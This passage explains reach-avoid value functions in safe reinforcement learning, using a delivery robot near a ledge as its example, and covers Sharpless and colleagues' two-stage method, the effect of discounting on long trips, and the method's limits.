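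- g(s), which is positive only in goal states;
- q(s), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in hazards.

The value of a path is the lower of two numbers, the highest g and the lowest q along it. A positive value means the agent reached the goal and never entered a hazard.

For the delivery robot, let g be 1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. Let q be the distance from the ledge in metres, or −5 after a fall:

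| What the robot does | Highest g | Lowest q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers, staying 2 metres from the ledge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Delivers, staying half a metre from the ledge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stands still, 2 metres from the ledge | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Drives off the ledge | −1 | −5 | −5 |

The length of the trip makes no difference, so the robot gains nothing by ending it early. A delay before the fall doesn't weaken the deterrent either, because every path from a doomed state includes the fall.

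The scales of g and q still matter. If q were −1 after a fall, falling would be no worse than standing still. The designer has to make q after a fall lower than the lowest g, but this comparison doesn't depend on how many steps remain.

Sharpless and colleagues show how to solve such a task in two stages. The agent first learns the best worst-case q it can maintain from each state. It then learns to reach the goal, with g in each state capped at that value, so a goal state from which the agent is bound to crash doesn't count as a success. In one of their tasks, a simulated F-16 has to enter a target airspace without crashing later.

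Discounting comes back in when the agent learns these values. Sharpless and colleagues describe a discounted version of the simpler problem of reaching a goal without entering a hazard first, because the undiscounted update isn't guaranteed to converge. With g as above and q always at least 1, the value at N steps from the goal is

2γ^N − 1.

At γ = 0.99, this is negative for any trip longer than 68 steps, even if the robot can complete it safely. Longer successful trips are still worth more than never reaching the goal, which is worth −1, so the best choice doesn't change. But the designer can no longer treat a negative value as proof that the task is impossible, and has to move γ closer to 1 for longer tasks.

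In their experiments, Sharpless and colleagues' algorithm was more successful, safer and faster than Lagrangian and earlier worst-event methods, with little or no tuning. Their theory is limited to cases where each action has only one possible outcome, so it doesn't show how to weigh a small chance of a fall against a larger one. The approach also no longer serves the original purpose of step costs. Before discounting, a 40-step delivery and a 4,000-step delivery have the same value if they stay equally far from the ledge, so a designer who cares about time or fuel has to add a separate objective for that.
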